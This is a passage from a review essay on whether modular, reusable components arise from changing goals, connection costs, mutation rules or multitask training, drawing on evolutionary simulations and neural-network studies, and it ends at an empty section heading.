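Each stretch under one goal slowly undoes what the other goal contributed. After many switches with ε = 0.01, the equations give these rows at the end of a stretch under goal 1.

| Time under each goal | Row (a, b) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.98, 0.01) |
| 10 | (0.90, 0.09) |
| 100 | (0.56, 0.43) |
| 1,000 | (0.50, 0.50) |

Modularity survives when each goal is held for much less time than 1/ε, which is 100 here. When each goal is held for much longer than that, the system behaves as if the goal were constant.

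Very fast switching does no harm in this example. It has the same effect as selecting for the average of the two goals, for which the best row is (1/(1 + ε), 0). Both the sum and the difference approach their final values at a rate of 2(1 + ε), about 100 times the slow rate under one goal, so evolution is faster and also produces a more modular result.

When two goals need slightly different modules, the population can follow the goal from one modular solution to the other only if each goal lasts longer than about η/r, where η is the distance between the solutions. If the goals switch faster than that, the population stays somewhere between the two. Parter and colleagues similarly argue that if goals change too fast for a circuit, the genome has no time to take up the information. In their simulations and in earlier ones, though, switching rates spanning several orders of magnitude worked,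 so the 20 generations in the original experiment were not a finely tuned choice.

The goals can also take unequal shares of the time. If goal 1 takes up only 10% of it, with fast switching and ε still at 0.01, the best row is (0.97, −0.02). At 1%, the best row is (0.83, −0.16). A rare goal loses its influence when its share of the time falls to about ε, the weight on cost. Similarly, rare modules in Redhardt and colleagues' networks appeared too few times to make the general solution worthwhile.

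### What the model leaves out

The same mathematics applies to systems of any size. With N inputs and a goal of k input–output pairs, change is fast in k directions and slow in the other N − k. With g goals of k pairs each, all directions become fast once gk is at least N, provided that N of the inputs are independent. A system with 100 inputs and 10 pairs per goal would need 10 goals to meet this condition.

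In one example with three inputs, each goal had two pairs. Under a constant goal, the best matrix was non-modular and had a penalty of 3.7ε. Switching between two goals produced a modular matrix with a penalty of 5ε. The modular matrix is therefore worse at any moment, and it persists only because the goals keep changing.

Kashtan and colleagues also used the model to explain why switching between random goals fails. In three or more dimensions, the solutions of two random goals form lines that almost never meet. The population then circles around the place where the lines are closest and does badly at both goals. Occasionally two nonmodular goals share a solution. Evolution reaches that solution quickly too, but it isn't modular. Any shared solution speeds up evolution, but modules appear only if the shared solution has them.

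The model is linear, so one matrix can satisfy all the modular goals at once. This limits what we can learn from it about recurrence, because a single constant goal containing all the input–output pairs would lead to the same modular matrix. The result depends on the pairs together leaving only one solution, not on whether they arrive in turns or all at once. For the logic circuits, change over time is essential to the set-up, because no circuit can compute the AND and OR versions at the same time with the same output. The model offers only a possible reason why that change helps.

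### Faster evolution on harder problems

The circuits in the 2005 experiment reached a perfect solution about six times faster when the goal kept changing. *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) studied this effect by measuring how many generations a random population needs to reach a given goal.

Switching goals sped up evolution more when the goal was harder. In logic circuits, the speedup grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under a fixed goal. If one goal takes ten times as long as another when fixed, its speedup is about five times as large, so it takes only about twice as long under switching goals. Across the simulations, which included RNA structures, the power ranged from 0.7 to 1. In the 2009 model it is exactly 1, because the cost factor ε is the only source of difficulty and has almost no effect on the speed under switching goals.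 Real search problems are also difficult because they have local peaks, where every small change makes things worse.

Switching goals can help a population leave such peaks when it would otherwise be stuck. This can help the search even without modules. Random goal changes also sometimes gave a mild speedup, but they usually prevented a good solution.

Kashtan suggested in a doctoral thesis that switching goals could speed up optimisation in engineering too. How widely this applies is uncertain. In December 2025, the University of Vermont described simulations by Frati, Cheney and others in which changing environments helped some populations reach higher fitness and hindered others. The large speedups should be expected only when the changing goals share subgoals.

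### Adapting to goals that never occurred before

Parter and colleagues tested whether evolution under changing goals also prepares circuits for new goals, because a component that works only under the two goals that produced it would be of limited use.

In the main circuit experiment, every goal used OR to combine two tests, one for each pair of inputs. Each test was either XOR or EQ, which is true when the two inputs are the same. The populations evolved under XOR–XOR, EQ–XOR and XOR–EQ, and each switch changed the test for one pair. After a few thousand generations, they could often adapt to the return of an old goal within a single generation, with one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations.

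To find the mutations responsible, the researchers searched the genome for positions whose content changed along with the goal. A few positions carried most of the information. In one circuit, a change at position 31 helped it adapt to EQ–XOR, and a change at position 28 helped it adapt to XOR–EQ. They called such positions genetic triggers because a small change there sets off a large, useful response.

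They also measured how far the effects of mutations spread. In circuits evolved under a fixed goal, a mutation in one module changed a median of 4% of the gate outputs in other modules. In circuits evolved under changing goals, this fell to 1%, while the effect on the mutated module itself rose slightly, from 12% to 14%. This is better evidence of specialisation than Qm, and it suggests that the modules the researchers had identified from the wiring had fairly separate functions.

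Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers of genomes that had evolved under fixed goals and under changing goals, set a goal that was new to both groups, and recorded which group's descendants took over. If the groups' evolutionary histories made no difference, each group would win half the time.

The genomes evolved under changing goals won about 75% of the runs when the new goal combined familiar subgoals in an unfamiliar way. EQ–EQ would be such a goal, because both tests are familiar but have never occurred together. The genomes won about 70% of the runs when one of the three parts was new, such as an AND in place of an XOR. They won about as often as they lost on random functions outside the modular pattern.

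The advantage is moderate. The circuits kept the same division of the problem under new goals, with X and Y in one part and Z and W in another. They could change one part without disturbing the rest, so even circuits that had not evolved under a goal with an AND test for X and Y could evolve one more easily. Three goals were enough to produce this result. It fits the theory of Schug and colleagues, in which a modest number of linked combinations allows a learner to handle the remaining ones, though the circuits here still have to evolve a little further to solve a new goal.

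The populations that evolved under changing goals were less diverse, so greater diversity does not explain their faster adaptation. The more goals a population had evolved under, the less its genomes varied. Parter and colleagues concluded that the readiness to change lies in each genome, which has to preserve more information about past goals and so has fewer positions that can mutate freely.

A second set of simulations used RNA, a chain molecule that folds into loops and stems. The genome was an RNA sequence, and the goal was a particular folded shape, such as the clover leaf of a transfer RNA. Changing the goal meant replacing one hairpin, a stem that ends in a loop, with an open loop. Sequences that had evolved under changing goals won about 68% of contests over new combinations of familiar shapes. They had no significant advantage when one of the shapes was new.

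The difference between circuits and RNA may come from the goals. An RNA molecule that folds into a shape with three separate parts is modular by definition, even under a fixed goal. A circuit can compute a modular function with either modular or tangled wiring, so changing goals can do more to make it modular. *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) discusses a broader parallel with machine learning, in which the ability to adapt to new environments corresponds to a learner's ability to handle new examples.

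Parter and colleagues also considered pairs of goals that share no subgoals but happen to have solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations that switch between such goals evolve to adapt quickly each time an old one returns, but they generally do very badly on new goals. Quick recovery after a switch is therefore not enough to identify a reusable component, because a short mutational path between two whole solutions produces the same recovery. Telling the two apart requires a test on a new goal.

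## Simulated evolution that needs no changing goals, or fails with them

A later attempt to repeat the retina experiment may also have failed because only a few mutations separated a complete solution to one goal from a complete solution to the other. In 2022 the AI Safety Camp team evolved small neural networks on the same task. In some runs the goal was always to find an object in both halves of the picture, and in others it switched between "both" and "either". The networks came out non-modular in both cases, and changing the mutation rate, the population size or the way of choosing parents made no difference.

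The team used a simpler rule for choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon's, because the exact rule didn't seem relevant to modularity. They also tested only the neural networks, which were easier to program, and skipped the logic circuits, where the original effect had been larger. They later included the circuits in a list of experiments they hoped other people would run, and noted that Kashtan still had the original code and seemed happy to share it. The failure therefore counts against the 2005 neural network result but doesn't test the stronger circuit result.

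### One switch, repeated many times

The team had expected selection to favour modular networks because, like the circuits with XOR modules, they need fewer changes when the goal switches. But a non-modular network may, by chance, need even fewer changes for one particular switch. Such a network has no advantage under selection for a single goal, but selection can favour it if the same switch keeps recurring.

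This explanation is hard to reconcile with the logic circuits, which also went through the same switch repeatedly but did become modular. The team also considered that their search might have been unable to find modular networks, whatever the goals.

They proposed a test called randomly sampled modularly varying goals. Each new goal would come from a large set whose members all share the same subtasks, and no goal would appear twice. Selection can't tune a network to a particular change of goal that never recurs, so only networks that keep the subtasks apart should adapt well every time. They admitted that the search might also fail to settle on anything. The retina task is too small for this test, since only 10 of the 16 ways to combine two yes-or-no answers depend on both of them. They suggested using pictures of two handwritten digits, x and y, instead. The network would have to output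 ax + by without receiving a and b as inputs, and a and b would change from time to time.

A reader of the proposal tried this on a small scale. Some networks learned the sum of two digits, x + y, for 100 passes through the data. Others learned ax + by, with a and b drawn at random from the nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8 and redrawn every 10 passes. For the last 10 passes, a and b were both 1, so all the networks finished on the same task. The experimenter then changed one digit while keeping the other fixed, and measured how much the network's activations changed relative to their size. If a network processes the digits separately, many activations should stay the same, so a lower score suggests more separation. Over about four runs of each, the score averaged about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with changing goals. Once or twice, a network with changing goals learned nothing.

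This drop of about 20% is hard to interpret, and the experimenter was not satisfied with the measure either. The score can miss even complete mixing of the digits. Suppose one neuron carries x and another carries y. Replacing them with neurons that carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 mixes the digits completely but preserves all distances and sizes, so the score doesn't change. Each run also had only nine random goals before the final one, and the trial did not include a comparison with changing goals that share no subtasks. The result is a reason to run the experiment properly, but it is little evidence for or against the team's explanation.

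### Other tests of switching goals

Nobody seems to have published an exact repetition of either 2005 experiment. The closest is a condition in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), published nine years before the team's attempt. Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved networks on almost the same retina task, with mutations that worked essentially as Kashtan and Alon's did. When they switched the goal between "both" and "either", modularity rose at some switching rates, but the effect was weak when the switches were far apart. This counts against the idea that repeating one switch always favours tangled networks.

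Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, cite further work in which the effect did not appear with other types of network. The effect of switching goals on neural networks therefore looks real but fragile, whereas one would expect the main cause of modularity in nature to be robust.

*Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, 2024) describes a more distantly related experiment, which used gradient-based training instead of evolution. It trained a linear network with gates that could turn groups of weights up or down. The gates learned faster than the weights and could not go negative or grow without limit. As the tasks alternated, the weights divided into modules for tasks or subtasks, and the gates learned to switch on the right ones, including for new combinations. Longer stretches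 on each task made later switches faster. Because the gates were built in, training had to specialize the groups of weights but did not have to produce a way of switching between them.

### A cost for connections under one fixed goal

The evidence is stronger on the separate question of whether changing goals are necessary. Clune and colleagues mainly tested whether networks become modular under a fixed goal if connections are penalized. The penalty reflects the resources a brain needs to build connections, maintain them and send signals along them. The goal was always "both". In the control runs, evolution selected networks only for correct answers. In the other runs, it also selected for a low total of squared connection lengths, but applied this penalty in only a quarter of its comparisons between networks. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with a population of 1,000.

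| | Correct answers only | With a connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (median Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one node that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" (median) | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" (median) | 222.5 | 12 |

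The last two rows come from additional runs, in which the researchers took networks that were perfect at one goal and switched the goal once. These networks had evolved under a single goal, so they could not have adapted to goal changes beforehand. This result suggested to the AI Safety Camp team that modular networks handle unfamiliar changes well, while tangled ones may be better at handling a change that keeps recurring.

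Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found perfect networks across almost the whole range, so selection for correct answers alone would not favor modular ones. The perfect networks with the lowest connection cost, however, were modular. Economy fully explains the modularity here, although it did not help produce the XOR modules in the switching circuits.

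Modularity still rose, to a Q of 0.35, when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs, so the modules do not come only from the layout of the retina, where short connections tend to join neighbours. Modularity also rose when they penalized the number of connections instead of their length. The networks became sparse and modular only when selection acted against connections. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not increase modularity or even reduce the number of connections.

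Part of the rise in Q is probably an artefact of having fewer links. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, generated random ten-node networks with no real modules and found an average Q of 0.278 with 20 links and 0.135 with 50. Normalising Q removed the difference. Clune and colleagues used raw Q, and penalising connections also raised it on a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once and so had no separate halves. The nodes that solved one half perfectly are much better evidence of modularity, because a sparse random network would hardly ever contain them.

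Nothing recurs across goals in this experiment. Patterns do recur within the task, because each of the 16 possible patterns on the left appears with each of the 16 on the right. But the control networks saw the same 256 pictures and did not become modular, so this recurrence can't account for the difference. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that specialised modules form only when subproblems recur across goals. It also comes close to refuting the same claim about reusable components. The module that detects objects on the left served only one goal while it evolved, but the fast adaptation suggests that it could already serve a second.

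A connection cost does not make a network use one part several times. In another task, networks had to compute XOR for five separate pairs of inputs. With the cost, they evolved a separate module for each pair in nearly every run, and without it they almost never did. These modules are duplicates, like the two adders in the networks that learned two sums. The XOR networks had a single layer between inputs and outputs and handled all five pairs at once, so they could not pass several pairs through the same XOR.

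Later studies found similar effects of connection costs in other settings. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost also leads networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy, and that hierarchy speeds up adaptation even after controlling for modularity. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), agents trained by reward developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement as the connection cost increased.

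Ellefsen and colleagues studied networks that kept learning during their lifetimes. Each network lived through three summers and three winters, with different foods in each season, and had to learn which were poisonous. Networks that evolved with a connection cost became more modular than control networks that went through the same alternating seasons. They also learned faster, forgot less during the other season, and had a separate part for handling reward and punishment. This part is a better candidate for real reuse than the five XOR modules because the reward and punishment signals arrive through the same two inputs all year, but here the need for it did recur from season to season.

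### Gene networks that hold several patterns

Cells in different parts of a body carry the same genes but switch on different combinations of them. In the plant *Arabidopsis*, some genes are active in the growing tips of both leafy shoots and flowers, while others are active only in flowers. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) asked what happens to a gene network that must produce several patterns of gene activity.

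Each network had ten genes, each of which could activate or repress any of the others. For the first 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one pattern of active and inactive genes, pattern I. The simulation tested each network 500 times, each time flipping each gene's state in the pattern with a probability of 0.15 and checking how closely the network restored the pattern. For another 1,500 generations, selection favoured networks that could restore both pattern I and a new pattern II. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states.

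Modularity increased in most of the 200 populations after the second pattern was added, and the modules tended to match the two groups of genes. In one example, the normalised score rose from −0.1 to 0.7. The scale differs slightly from Kashtan and Alon's because 1 stands for the best of 1,000 random networks. Links between the groups are harmful because, if a gene that has to change state helps to activate one that has to stay the same, its influence reverses when the pattern changes and pushes the second gene the wrong way.

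Adding a third pattern that divided the genes into smaller groups produced more modules. While both patterns were still required, modularity stayed at the same level for at least 10,000 more generations. In contrast, the circuits that evolved under switching goals lost their modularity within tens of generations once the switching stopped.

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner offer this as a route to modularity that does not depend on a changing environment, but it still involves recurrence. One half of the pattern appears in two contexts, which in an organism might be two kinds of cell, and the network has to handle both in every generation. When the two patterns shared no gene states, modularity did not rise, even though every population evolved networks that could produce both. The experiment therefore supports a link between modules and recurrence, with two contexts again being enough, and refutes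 only the idea that the contexts must alternate over evolutionary time.

The network also shows reuse, since its only copy of the group of unchanging genes does the same job in both patterns. In a further test, the researchers evolved networks on three patterns and then added a fourth, which joined one half of the third pattern to the other half of the second. The networks acquired the fourth pattern much faster than random patterns. Parter and colleagues' circuits, also evolved on three goals, had a similar advantage with new combinations of familiar parts.

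This result depends on the selection method. Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, ran the model with a standard genetic algorithm that copied the ten best networks unchanged into each new generation and chose parents in small tournaments. Modularity fell when the second pattern was introduced. It rose instead when they stopped copying the best networks unchanged and made each network's chance of reproducing proportional to its fitness.

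When they used the same set of disturbed patterns for a whole run instead of drawing new ones in each generation, modularity was lower in one comparison and did not emerge in another. So some variation in the test cases seems to matter even with a fixed goal, perhaps because it moves the population out of flat regions where neighbouring networks are equally fit.

The fittest networks in these runs were usually not the most modular. Qin and colleagues took 40 fit but tangled networks and deleted every link between the two groups of genes, which made 24 of them fitter. The improved networks were only a few mutations away, on a path that the mutation rule made more likely, yet they had not evolved. The researchers could not fully explain why.

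The AI Safety Camp team changed the rule for choosing parents, among other things, in its failed retina replication. Qin and colleagues' results make this change a plausible cause of the failure, although the team tried several rules.

### Mutations that multiply

Most simulations mutate the strength of a connection by adding a random number to it. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) argues that multiplying by a random number is more realistic. Mutations add to or subtract from the binding energy between two molecules, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy.

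Whether a mutation adds to a connection's strength or multiplies it matters most when the connection is weak. If the strength is 0.01, adding 0.1 makes the connection eleven times as strong, while multiplying by 1.5 only raises the strength to 0.015. Weak connections therefore tend to stay weak under multiplication. In addition, undoing a multiplication by 0.5 takes a multiplication by 2, which is rarer if the random multipliers are spread evenly around 1. The results did not depend on this asymmetry, because they also held when increases and decreases were equally likely.

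In the simplest test, two numbers should sum to 1. The solutions lie on the line a + b = 1, which is also goal 1 in Kashtan and colleagues' solvable model, where a constant goal led to a tangled solution near (½, ½). Friedlander and colleagues' populations spread out along this line with additive mutations but gathered near its ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with multiplicative ones. Multiplicative mutations therefore remove one of the two connections under a single goal, but the goal does not determine which one. In Kashtan and colleagues' model, a second goal was needed to make (1, 0) the right end.

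In a larger model, signals act on an intermediate layer of proteins, which act on genes. Two matrices, A and B, describe the two sets of connections, and the goal is for their product to equal a given matrix G. If each signal should affect only its own gene, G has nonzero numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Infinitely many tangled pairs of matrices give this product, because the second matrix can undo the mixing done by the first. Additive mutations led to such pairs, whereas multiplicative mutations led to matrices with one strong element in each row and column, so each signal had its own path to its gene. Evolution reached high fitness with both kinds of mutation while the goal stayed the same.

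The time modular structure took to appear grew roughly as the number of signals to the power of 1.2, so doubling the signals multiplied the time by about 2.3. Friedlander and colleagues warn that if selection is too strict, the population can't escape from non-modular solutions. This agrees with what happened in Qin and colleagues' gene networks.

In this model, nothing recurs across goals, and nothing needs to recur within the goal for modules to form. Modules form only when the goal already consists of independent parts, and they match those parts. When every signal should affect every gene, multiplicative mutations still remove as many connections as possible, but the result is sparse without being modular. With one path from each signal to its own gene, the modules are separate, but nothing is reused. The model is therefore a counterexample to the claim that modules need changing goals,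 but not to the claim that reusable components need recurrence.

Friedlander and colleagues expect multiplicative mutations to widen the range of conditions under which switching goals produce modules. Some evidence supports such combinations. In Clune and colleagues' experiment, a connection cost and switching goals together produced more modularity than either alone. Espinosa-Soto found that sparseness is neither necessary nor sufficient for modules in gene networks, but that it strengthens the effect of selection for additional patterns. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019), which focuses on tools for engineers rather than biology, lists noise in how a genome translates into a network as another possible cause.

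 *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* credits the simulations behind this idea to work that Høverstad published in 2011.

### Gene transfer in a changing environment

Bacteria can pick up pieces of DNA from one another, a process called horizontal gene transfer. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals*, Sun and Deem (2007) simulated its effect on model proteins. Each protein is a sequence of 120 units, and its structure determines which 346 pairs of units affect each other. The environment assigns a random value to every possible interaction, and a protein's fitness depends on the values for its own pairs.

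The simulation had 300 structures with 1,000 sequences each. In every round, the sequences mutated, exchanged segments of ten units with other sequences of the same structure, and competed. Every 20 rounds the environment changed, and each interaction had a 40% chance of getting a new random value. The structures evolved much more slowly. Each one went through 10,000 changes of environment before selection kept the 5% whose sequences had done best overall.

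Over time, a growing share of interacting pairs fell inside the segments that sequences exchange. A segment whose units interact mainly with each other keeps its value when it moves to another sequence, so a useful one can spread quickly after the environment changes. Modularity grew only when the simulation included both gene transfer and a changing environment. When the environment stayed constant, even structures that started out highly modular became less so. Modularity also grew when transfers had random lengths and starting points, so the effect did not depend on fixed segment borders.

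The environment does change here, but Sun and Deem did not build any shared subgoals into it. Kashtan and Alon, by contrast, found no modules when they switched between unrelated goals. Successive environments in Sun and Deem's simulation do overlap, since 60% of the interactions keep their values at each change. If this overlap were responsible for the modularity, modularity should have grown more slowly when a larger share of the interactions changed, but it grew faster. It also grew faster when changes were more frequent, until they came more often than every five rounds, which was too fast for the sequences to adapt.

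The need to adapt recurs, and gene transfer adds another form of repetition. With 500 pairs of sequences and a 10% chance of exchange for each of 12 segments, a structure's population makes about 600 exchanges per round, or 12,000 between environmental changes. Each exchange tests a segment in a new sequence. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* conjectures that modularity will arise in any population that combines gene transfer, a changing environment and a difficult search problem.

 

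The version of the model in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) again moves fixed blocks of equal length, about as often as mutations occur.

A segment that spreads in this way does the same job in many different sequences, which is closer to reuse than anything in the model with multiplicative mutations. But each protein uses the segment only once, so the reuse is across a population and not within any one system. Sun and Deem also chose the figure of 10,000 environmental changes per round of structural selection, so it doesn't show how few would have been enough.

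## Neural networks trained on many tasks at once

In simulated evolution with switching goals, modules survive because they make the next change of goal easier. Training a neural network on many tasks at once removes this advantage. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the total error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Either the total covers every task, or the tasks alternate in batches too short for the weights to settle on any one of them. When several tasks depend on the same weight, they all influence how it changes.

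Training on many tasks at once corresponds to very fast switching between goals in Kashtan and colleagues' matrix model, which works only if one system can satisfy every goal at once. Multitask networks can do this, unlike the logic circuits, because they have either an extra input that indicates the current task or separate outputs for each task. If reusable components form in these networks, something other than the need to adapt to the next goal must cause them to form.

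### Clusters of units that serve several tasks

Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks of the kind that neuroscientists give to people and animals, involving working memory, decisions, categories and holding back a response. The units of a recurrent network feed back into each other, so the network can hold information over time. The researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each task. Units with similar patterns of variation across the tasks formed clusters.

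When the researchers silenced a cluster, the network got worse at every task that involved a particular computation, but not at the others. The networks could also perform certain tasks they hadn't been trained on if the researchers combined the inputs that indicate familiar tasks. For example, they might add the input for "respond in the opposite direction" to the difference between the inputs for a delayed and an immediate response.

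*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) used 15 related tasks to investigate why the damage was so selective. In MemoryPro, the network receives a direction on a circle, waits after the stimulus disappears, and then responds in the same direction. In MemoryAnti, it must respond in the opposite direction. Other tasks require an immediate response, or a judgement about whether two directions belong to the same category.

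Leaving out noise, the activity h of the units follows

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b),

where u is the input, W_rec holds the connections between units, W_in holds the connections from the inputs, b is a constant, τ sets the speed and σ is a smooth function that keeps activity positive. The input stays constant within each stage of a task, such as the memory stage. The network then has fixed points, which are states where dh/dt is zero. A ring of them can store a direction, because a state that starts near one part of the ring stays there. Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure, together with the dynamics around it, a dynamical motif.

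To test whether two tasks use the same motif, the researchers blended the two inputs that indicate the tasks, changing the mix in steps of 5%, and located the fixed points at each step. If the points moved smoothly from their positions in one task to those in the other, the researchers counted them as one structure. A jump suggests two structures but doesn't prove it, because the points might have moved smoothly along a different path between the two inputs.

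A network trained on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti used the same ring for both tasks. The tasks diverged only while the stimulus was present. During that period, an unstable fixed point lay between two stable ones. The task input moved the unstable point slightly, so the state fell to one side of it in MemoryPro and to the other in MemoryAnti.

Two tasks were therefore enough for sharing. Even a network trained on MemoryPro alone used its ring at two stages, first to hold the direction and then to produce the response. At the end of the wait, the ring rotated into a position where it affected the output units. This counts as reuse under a single task only if storing a direction and reporting it are different problems, so I would not treat it as a clear counterexample to the claim that reuse needs several contexts.

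The researchers had expected networks to share motifs because units were scarce. However, networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs. This is evidence against a shortage of units as the cause, but most of their networks had a penalty on squared weights and activity, which may still have encouraged sharing.

In networks trained on all 15 tasks, the motifs matched clusters of units, though imperfectly. Silencing one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response, because the ring no longer rotated into the position that drives the output. Silencing another harmed the tasks that required a response in the opposite direction. The cut-off between clusters was arbitrary, and disabling some motifs required silencing two neighbouring clusters.

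Clusters are also easy to miss. Networks whose units could have negative as well as positive activity had similar groupings of tasks, but these groupings did not line up with individual units, so Yang and colleagues' method could not have found them. This fits Dorrell and colleagues' theory, in which requiring activity to be non-negative helps give each variable its own neurons.

Not every pair of tasks shared a motif. Responding immediately in the direction of the stimulus and responding after a delay in the opposite direction had separate stimulus dynamics, and three of the 15 tasks had a stage that resembled no other. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar result in 20 networks trained on five choice tasks. The networks used largely overlapping patterns of activity for four of the tasks and a nearly separate pattern for the fifth, in which the options arrive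 one after another. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) provides some biological support. In recordings from monkeys that switched between three related tasks, the same patterns of brain activity carried the relevant information in more than one task.

### Reusing old parts in a new task

Driscoll and colleagues then trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze the existing weights, and added MemoryAnti by training only the connections from its new task input. In a network of 256 units, this trains 256 weights and leaves the 65,536 recurrent weights unchanged. The networks learned the task quickly.

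They also varied which tasks came first, which bears directly on how much recurrence a network needs.

| Tasks learned first | Motifs they supply | Learning MemoryAnti afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 others | Everything needed | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Reversal and memory | About as fast and as good |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory only | Slow and variable |
| None | None | Much slower, or failed |

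Two tasks with the right parts were about as useful for MemoryAnti as 14. The other twelve added practice in related skills but no motif that MemoryAnti required. In the theory of coverage, too, near-copies of familiar tasks contribute little.

The networks in the third row did eventually learn MemoryAnti with their recurrent weights frozen, but they reused only the memory motif. Their stimulus dynamics were new and did not match those of the earlier tasks. Learning a new task with frozen recurrent weights therefore doesn't by itself establish that a network reused a particular component. The researchers had to trace the fixed points to determine which components the networks had reused.

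### Finding a part and showing that it is reused

A cluster of units, a dense patch of connections, or a set of weights that one task depends on is evidence that a part exists. A part is reused only if it performs the same function in at least two tasks. Silencing a cluster can't quite establish this, because a cluster that matters for two tasks could contain a separate mechanism for each.

Csordás and colleagues make a related objection to any analysis at the level of units. A unit can simply pass on signals while different weights do the computing for different tasks, so they searched for subsets of weights instead. Each weight in the frozen network starts with a 90% probability of being kept, and training adjusts these probabilities so that the network still performs the chosen subtask with as few weights as possible. The result is a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to delete.

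In their test for specialisation on addition and multiplication, a feedforward network reduced to its addition weights mostly added even when the input specified multiplication. An LSTM reduced the same way tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled. In both networks, the weights for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between.

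Csordás and colleagues tested for reuse with a double-addition task, and it produced two adders. They suggest this happened because routing is hard to learn, so sharing depends more on common inputs and outputs than on similar computation. To use one adder for two pairs of numbers, a network has to convert both pairs to the same format, pass them to the same place and send each answer to its own output. In an ordinary network, only the weights can do this routing, and the same weights also transform the data. Routing corresponds to the interface cost h in the break-even formula, and the experiments suggest that h is high for gradient descent.

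In a further experiment, every task used the same handwritten digits but scrambled the pixels differently. A new first layer could undo the scrambling, so the tasks could share all later layers. The researchers trained the tasks one after another, froze the weights that each task occupied and gave every task a fresh first layer. Later tasks used few of the frozen weights as long as free ones remained. Sharing rose only once a layer was full, which happened soonest in the small output layer. Initializing the masks with a strong bias toward occupied weights did force the later layers to share, which showed that a shared solution was available.

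Networks also learned separate weights for combinations of familiar parts. SCAN is a set of simple commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into a series of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of command, then searched for the weights needed for a subset that included "jump" alone and other verbs in combinations, but not "jump" in combinations. If the networks had a general part for "twice", these weights should also have handled "jump twice". The weights mostly failed on combinations with "jump", and in one LSTM the search had deleted almost half the output weights for jumping. The network had evidently stored weights specific to those combinations, even though general rules would have covered them.

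The set-ups differ in the respect that Csordás and colleagues identified as decisive, so these results may not contradict the shared ring. All 15 tasks in Driscoll and colleagues' networks use the same output units, and most can use the same stimulus inputs. One pair of tasks comes closer to testing routing, because their stimuli arrive through separate channels, called modalities. Silencing the cluster for one channel harmed the tasks that relied on it, yet both tasks in the pair stored the direction on the same ring. A recurrent network can therefore bring data from different inputs to one component. The LSTM that computed two sums did not, even when it received the pairs one at a time, perhaps because each sum also had its own output.

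### A test that varied the amount of reuse

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, point to a distinction between reusing a result and reusing an operation, which removes some of the remaining conflict. A network reuses a result when it computes it once and passes it to several outputs, and it reuses an operation when it applies it to different inputs. If three outputs all depend on whether X and Y differ, for example, a single XOR block can connect to all three without routing. If the outputs instead depend on three different pairs of variables, a feedforward network has to learn XOR separately for each pair. Patil and colleagues study reuse of a result, while the double addition tests reuse of an operation.

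The networks learned logic functions. In one function, three gates depend on all four inputs, two further gates depend on those three, and each of those two feeds eight of the 16 outputs. A network with hidden layers of three and two units can learn this function. But wider networks, trained in the ordinary way, spread the computation over nearly all their available units, and the wider the network, the more units it used. No compact component formed, even though the subproblem recurred across 16 outputs.

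The researchers therefore removed units step by step, retraining the network after each step, for as long as the network kept its accuracy. Then they did the same with individual connections. Removing only connections usually revealed the two gates but not the three densely connected ones below them, while removing units before connections revealed both layers.

An automatic procedure then grouped units whose connections led to similar units in later layers, and merged strongly connected groups in neighbouring layers into modules. "Recovered" here means the procedure found a module in the pruned network that matched the known subfunction. This doesn't show that the original network contained such a module or that the module would work in a new task.

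With this method, Patil and colleagues reduced the number of outputs that used the two gates. The success rate rose and fell with that number. They found the same trend when they varied how often a network with two partly overlapping groups of inputs used each group's subfunction, and again in a deeper function with several levels. They suggest that building the gates from the shared layer below may not be efficient when few outputs use them. This is the break-even count in an actual network. Pruning creates pressure to save resources, and each additional output that uses the gates makes sharing them more worthwhile.

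Some of the trend could come from the detection method, which groups units by comparing their downstream connections and has less to compare when there are fewer outputs. Still, few experiments vary the number of uses without changing the subproblem, and the trend in this one is in the direction that the weak version of the claim predicts. The experiment does not establish a universal threshold, because the success rate also depended on the depth of the network.

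### How many tasks it takes to form a shared code

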